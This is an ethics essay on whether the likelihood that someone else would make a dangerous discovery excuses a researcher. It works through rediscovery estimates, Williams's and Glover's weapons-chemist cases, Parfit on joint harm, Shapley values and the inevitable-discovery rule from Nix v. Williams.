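Forecasts of rediscovery can be scored only when the paper is withheld. If journals publish whenever forecasters think rediscovery is likely, only the low forecasts get tested, and nobody learns whether the high ones were right. One solution is to randomly choose which borderline papers to delay for a year. If forecasters gave each of forty delayed papers a 10% chance of rediscovery in that year, about four rediscoveries would fit their forecasts, while fifteen would mean the forecasts were much too low.

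### A worked estimate

Suppose that a university laboratory finds a simple way to make a crop fungus resist every approved fungicide, and publishes a paper on it. In the comparison world, the laboratory doesn't publish the paper or tell anyone about the method, but everyone else has the same staff, money and plans as on the day before the paper was submitted. The lead time ends when somebody else publishes the method, so it continues if a company finds the method and keeps it secret.

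The rivals share some causes of success and failure. One agency funds most of this research. There is a 30% chance that it will end its program, leaving the field quiet, and a 50% chance that it will renew the program and work will continue steadily. In the remaining 20% of cases, it renews the program and a cheap automated testing tool also spreads, making the field busy. The table gives each rival's yearly chance of finding and publishing the method.

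| Possible rival | Quiet field | Steady field | Busy field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another university group | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| A fungicide company | 0.5% | 3% | 10% |
| A government laboratory | 0.5% | 2% | 8% |
| Anyone not on the list | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| At least one of them | 2.5% | 12.4% | 40.4% |

The last row assumes that, once we know how active the field is, one rival's success doesn't depend on another's. It equals 1 minus the product of the rivals' chances of failing. If the field stays in the same condition, the chance that nobody has published the method after *n* years is

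0.3 × 0.975^*n* + 0.5 × 0.876^*n* + 0.2 × 0.596^*n*.

This gives the following distribution.

| Lead time | Probability |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 15% |
| 1 to 2 years | 11% |
| 2 to 5 years | 20% |
| 5 to 10 years | 17% |
| 10 to 20 years | 15% |
| More than 20 years | 22% |

The median wait is about six years. The average is nearly 17, but almost three-quarters of that comes from the quiet field and depends on conditions staying the same for decades. Capping each wait at 20 years lowers the average to nine.

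Ignoring the shared causes makes a long wait look much less likely. If we average each rival's chances across the three conditions and then treat the rivals as independent, the chance of rediscovery in the first year is 16%, almost the same as before, but the chance of a wait longer than 20 years falls from 22% to 3%. Averaging too soon hides the cases in which nobody was close, as it did with the uncertain rediscovery rates earlier.

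The estimate is also sensitive to the chance of a quiet field. Raising that chance from 30% to 50%, and lowering the chance of a steady field by the same amount, moves the median wait from six years to nine. The chance of a wait longer than 20 years drops to 5% if the agency is certain to renew the program and rises to 61% if it is certain to end it. The researcher might therefore learn more by asking the agency about its plans than by refining her figures for any one laboratory.

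## Whether "someone else would have done it" excuses

If a researcher can prove that a rival would have done the same dangerous work just as soon, whether that excuses her is still a moral question. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known example in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job would certainly go to a contemporary of George's who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster. He is offering George the job partly because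 this other man alarms him.

A utilitarian, who thinks people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, would tell George to take the job. His family would be better off and the weapons would take longer to develop. Williams traces this answer to consequentialism, the broader view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. On this view, it makes no difference whether George or someone else brings about an outcome, and George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, which Williams calls negative responsibility.

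George's case for taking the job is stronger than the usual would-have-happened-anyway defense because he would slow the research by taking it. He could therefore offer a justification, which shows that an act was right, rather than an excuse, which is only a reason to blame someone less for a wrong act. A scientist whose rival is no worse than she is can say only that she made no difference.

Williams thinks the utilitarian answer is wrong because people are specially responsible for what they do themselves. George may have built his life around opposing these weapons, and a utilitarian would have him set that aside because another man wants the opposite. Williams considers this an attack on George's integrity, because it separates his actions from his convictions.

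However, Williams does not think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his second example, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim kills the other one. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably, though not obviously, right that Jim should do it. He suggests it may matter that the villagers are standing in front of Jim, while George's potential victims are hypothetical.

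Williams thinks a utilitarian can't justify George's refusal by counting his guilt as a reason against taking the job. If taking the job is right, the guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards. A utilitarian who gave weight to such feelings would also have to count the discomfort that bigots feel at living near a harmless minority.

### Glover's reply

Jonathan Glover discussed the same kind of case in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation, Glover 2003). He imagines a weapons scientist who truthfully says that if he doesn't do the research, someone else will. Few people would accept the same defense from a hired killer, but anyone who judges acts by their consequences has trouble explaining why it doesn't excuse him.

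Glover's main answer is that the scientist has usually overlooked some consequences of his choice. If he refuses the job, he can look for more useful research, which his replacement might never have done. Refusing on principle may also slightly change what his colleagues think of weapons work, and it leaves him free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job planning to do just enough to avoid being fired, he has to deceive people constantly, and may find it hard to keep that habit out of the rest of his life.

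Williams doubted that George was prominent enough to set an example. Glover also expects most scientists to have little influence, but even a little can determine whether a scientist should refuse if refusing has no direct effect. Influence can also build on itself, in what Glover calls a spiral. For example, when a small party loses votes, people think it can't win, so it loses more. One chemist's refusal might make the next more likely in the same way, although it is very hard to predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow.

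Kagan (2011) points out in *Do I Make a Difference* that consequentialism plainly condemns an act whose own results are bad overall. The difficult cases are acts whose own results are not bad overall. Glover accepts that a scientist with no influence, a large family and no prospect of other work may be right to take the weapons job. He rejects the principle that evil may come into the world but not through me, which he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, because other people may be harmed when the scientist keeps his hands clean.

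Glover also denies that George would lose his integrity by overruling his feelings. He gives the example of someone who is revolted by experiments on animals, but who thinks about their medical value and decides that the first reaction was exaggerated. This reply is partly right, but the person in the example has found a reason to think the experiments acceptable, while George has learned only that another man is willing to do the weapons research.

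Glover stresses that judging an act is different from judging a person, so we can admire a man who can't bring himself to join a weapons program and still think he chose wrongly. Conversely, a scientist who joined for the salary may have done the least harmful thing available if a keen rival would have taken her place. That doesn't improve our opinion of her motives if she thought of the rival only when people criticized her years later.

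Glover is less tolerant of the claim that a contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. On the second, each takes one bean from every bowl and says he has harmed nobody, because no one would notice one missing bean. The villagers still lose their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm. A hundred papers that each made a pathogen imperceptibly easier to grow could do damage in the same way. A complete recipe is different, because a second copy may do no further harm.

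### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories independently publish the same method for making a toxin on the same day. If neither had published, the method would have stayed unknown for another ten years. As with the two proofs of Parisi's conjecture, each paper's counterfactual impact is zero, but together they brought the danger forward by a decade.

In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considers a simpler case in which X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter leaves the victim worse off, given what the other does, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together cause harm.

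To decide who is jointly responsible, Parfit looks for the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Without the word "smallest", the group could include people who had nothing to do with the harm. By this test, the two laboratories together caused the harm. But there can be more than one smallest group. If a weapon needs any two of three results, and three laboratories publish one each, any two of the laboratories could have prevented the weapon by not publishing.

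George may have a better excuse under this test. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks someone into drinking a poison that will soon cause a painful death. Y then saves another person's life in a way that also kills the poisoned victim immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y acts rightly and X is the real murderer, because the victim would have lived if X alone had acted differently. If the head of the weapons program could have prevented the harm by closing the program, George is in something like Y's position. The two laboratories are in a different position, because neither was making the best of a harm that the other had already made certain.

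The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a joint result into individual shares. The calculation adds the parties one at a time, in every possible order, and each party's share is the average change that occurs when it joins. With two identical laboratories, whichever joins first accounts for all ten years and the other adds nothing, so each averages five. If one laboratory would have needed a year longer than the other, it accounts for nine years when it joins first and none when it joins second, an average of 4.5.

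| Years by which the danger comes earlier | Both publish on the same day | Second laboratory is a year behind |
|---|---|---|
| Individual impact of the first | 0 | 1 |
| Individual impact of the second | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the first | 5 | 5.5 |
| Shapley value of the second | 5 | 4.5 |
| Impact of both together | 10 | 10 |

Shapley values always add up to the joint impact, but they depend on whom we include and how institutions are divided. Suppose one agency funded both laboratories and neither could have worked without it. If we include the agency, it gets two-thirds of the total and each laboratory's share drops from a half to a sixth, though neither laboratory has acted differently. If we leave out the agency and the first laboratory splits into two independent ones, each able to make the discovery, all three get a third, so the original institution's total share rises from a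 half to two-thirds.

A laboratory's share of the impact does not measure its share of the blame. In the last column of the table, the second laboratory gets 4.5 years even if it stopped work when it read the first one's paper and never published. The two may also differ in blame because one knew about the danger and the other had no reason to suspect it. And if two people each fire a fatal shot at the same victim, both are fully guilty of murder.

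Shapley values are also a poor guide to what anyone should do. Parfit describes 100 trapped miners whom any four rescuers can save. A fifth rescuer could join the four, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If she joins, her Shapley value is an equal share of the miners, or 20 lives. But the other four will save the miners without her, so if she joins them, ten people die unnecessarily. In a second version, there are only four rescuers, and one of them could save 50 people elsewhere. Her share of the miners is 25, but if she leaves, all 100 die. In both versions, she should compare the total number of people who would survive under each choice. Likewise, a laboratory's share of one half doesn't mean that it could have prevented half the harm by stopping alone.

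### Keeping out someone worse

The defense is most persuasive when the replacement would have done more harm. Suppose George would cause 60 units of expected harm in the job and his rival 100. If the rival is certain to get the post otherwise, George prevents 40 units by taking it. But in a real case the replacement is uncertain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the laboratory would hire the rival, a 30% chance that it would hire an ordinary chemist who would cause 50 units, and a 20% chance that it would hire nobody. The expected harm if George refuses is then 65 units, so taking the job prevents only 5. If he could do 10 units of good elsewhere, he should refuse.

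George therefore needs evidence about this particular rival and about whether the laboratory would fill the post, since a field usually shrinks a little when someone leaves it. He shouldn't ignore even a small chance that his refusal would end a very dangerous project. Parfit points out that if each of many reactor components had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, ignoring those chances would soon lead to one.

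George also has to remain more cautious than the rival would have been. His employer may promote people who get results, or replace him if he is too slow, and he may find that he enjoys the work. The older chemist's argument would also apply to George's first promotion, so he should decide in advance what would make him leave, and keep checking whether the rival is still a threat. Rotblat left Los Alamos when the competitor that had justified his work turned out not to exist.

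The reason must also have been available to George when he chose. If he learns ten years later that a reckless candidate had applied, he can be glad he took the job, but he can't claim he took it to keep the other man out.

### What courts do with the claim

Courts face similar claims when they decide who caused an injury. They usually ask whether it would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Under this but-for test, neither of the two laboratories caused the harm, nor did either of Parfit's shooters cause the death. Many courts therefore make an exception for multiple sufficient causes. In the standard example, two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house. Both people count as causes because either fire would have been enough to destroy it.

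The exception applies because both fires reached the house. A fire that was still a mile away did not burn it, and its approach doesn't excuse the person who started the first fire. A court may still consider the second fire when valuing the loss, because a house that was about to burn down was worth less. This resembles the difference between causing a danger and bringing it forward by a short time.

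American criminal courts also have a rule for things that would have happened anyway. *Nix v. Williams* (1984) concerned a ten-year-old girl who disappeared in Des Moines, Iowa, on Christmas Eve 1968. Police drove the suspect, Robert Williams, back to the city after telling his lawyer that they would not question him. A detective got him to talk anyway, and he led them to her body. The US Supreme Court had already held that the detective's conduct violated Williams's right to a lawyer, and courts often exclude evidence that police obtain illegally.

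However, 200 volunteers had already been searching for the girl, according to the opinion published by FindLaw. One team was two and a half miles from the body when officers suspended the search because the suspect had begun to cooperate. The organizer had divided maps of two counties into squares. He also had a map of the next county and testified that he would have continued the search there in the same way. The body was beside a culvert, one of the places he had told the volunteers to check. According to testimony, they would have needed another three to five hours to find it.

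The Supreme Court allowed the evidence. The prosecution had to prove "by a preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) that lawful means would have led to the same discovery (quoted in the Judicial Yuan's *Nix v. Williams (Williams II)*, from a Taiwanese collection of American decisions).

A scientist who uses the would-have-happened-anyway defense should look for evidence like this search, which began before the violation, had people and a plan, and stopped only because the suspect was about to reveal what the searchers were looking for. Even so, the suspect called the organizer's testimony an after-the-fact rationalization. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Reversal* argued that the rule was not "unduly speculative" if courts applied it properly. Nagler (1985) titled a paper on the case *Nix v. Williams: Conjecture Enters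 the Exclusionary Rule*.

This rule would give a researcher only limited help. The party claiming inevitability has the burden of proof, and the alternative has to be lawful. The police could not have argued that another detective would have questioned the suspect illegally, yet a researcher who cites a reckless rival makes that kind of argument. The rule also decides only what a jury may hear, and the Court did not conclude that the detective had done nothing wrong. It wanted to put the police in the position they would have been in without the misconduct, and it did not require them to show good faith.

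"More likely than not" is also too low a standard for judging a hazardous discovery. A court needs a cutoff because it must either admit evidence or exclude it. But a discovery that would probably have come soon anyway can still have a long average lead time, because in the less likely case nobody else was close.

### Credit for the same discovery

If inevitability cancels blame, it should cancel credit as well. Parfit imagines that he can save either one person's life or another person's arm. Someone else will certainly save the life if he doesn't, but nobody else can save the arm. He thinks he should save the arm, and that for moral purposes saving the life would not count as a benefit. By the same reasoning, a scientist who discovers a drug a week before her rivals has done very little for the patients who take it in later decades.

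People rarely withhold credit for a discovery on the grounds that someone else would have made it. Newton and Leibniz are both famous for inventing calculus, though each man's work is good evidence that the other was replaceable. Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that somebody else would have done his work, shared the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year. Accepting the prize was consistent with what he said, because a prize can reward skill and effort as well as impact. But anyone who claims credit for what they did, regardless of who else might have done it, should accept blame on the same basis.

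A researcher who counts only the difference she made has to measure benefits and harms against the same alternative. Suppose a discovery saves 1,000 lives a year, creates a 1% chance of an attack each year, and came two years earlier than it would have without her. If she accepts only those two years of risk, about two percentage points, she can claim only the 2,000 lives saved in that time, not the lives saved over forty years.

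The harms and benefits need not be symmetrical. If an attack in those two years did permanent damage, the harm would last long after the benefit of having the treatment early had ended. There may also be practical reasons to reward discoverers who had close rivals, since the hope of a reward helps attract those rivals. But the same argument supports blaming replaceable people for dangerous work, because the prospect of blame may discourage their replacements.

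### When many people use the same excuse

Suppose twenty chemists, including George, are qualified for the weapons job, and each of the other nineteen has a 90% chance of refusing it. The chance that at least one of them would accept is 86%, so George can truthfully say that someone else would probably take it. If each had a 99% chance of refusing, that chance would be 17%. The excuse is therefore partly self-fulfilling, because it becomes more accurate as more people rely on it. The safety-minded AI researchers who each expected a colleague to do the work may have been in this situation.

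One response is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover doubts that this helps, citing an argument by the philosopher David Lyons. To describe George's situation fully, the question has to be what would happen if every chemist took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise have taken it. The answer is then the same as for George alone. Other philosophers have proposed leaving some facts about other people out of the description, but Glover thinks this can lead to disaster. A country might disarm because it would be best if every country did, and then be destroyed because it was the only one that disarmed.

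But Lyons's description treats the other chemists' willingness to do the work as fixed, when a shared policy against such work would change it. Under Parfit's more practical test, a person whose act has the best consequences available to her should still ask whether she belongs to a group that could do better together, and whether she could persuade the group to do so.

Suppose two laboratories are considering a risky experiment. If both run it, they check each other's precautions and the expected harm is 8 units. If only one does, nobody checks its precautions and the expected harm is 10. If neither does, there is no harm. Each laboratory can correctly say that, since the other is going ahead, it reduces the expected harm by joining in. They would still do much better if they talked and both stopped. The flu researchers who paused their work in 2012 showed that such a group can sometimes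 be small enough to organize.

A policy that would be good if all chemists followed it may achieve nothing if George follows it alone and can't persuade anybody else. Some philosophers would reply that if the other chemists reason as he does, his refusal is evidence that they will refuse too, and so counts in favor of refusing. Other philosophers think this evidence is irrelevant unless he can influence the other chemists.

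There may also be a duty of fairness. Glover accepts that it is unfair to stop pushing a car while others are still pushing, because they then have to push harder. He sees no such unfairness in failing to vote, because it doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. But Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on his essay, points out that someone who cares about fairness may think it wrong to leave the effort to others even if they are no worse off. Suppose most laboratories give up a dangerous line of research and one continues, expecting no competition. On this view, it wrongs the laboratories that stopped, even if a newcomer would otherwise have taken its place.

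Glover recognized that it could be dangerous for everyone to accept his view, because people are good at finding reasons to do what suits them. He concluded that even when the excuse is sound, it may sometimes be better not to publicize it. For example, a well-known researcher who tells an interviewer that somebody else would have done her work may be right, but her saying so may still make others more likely to do dangerous work.
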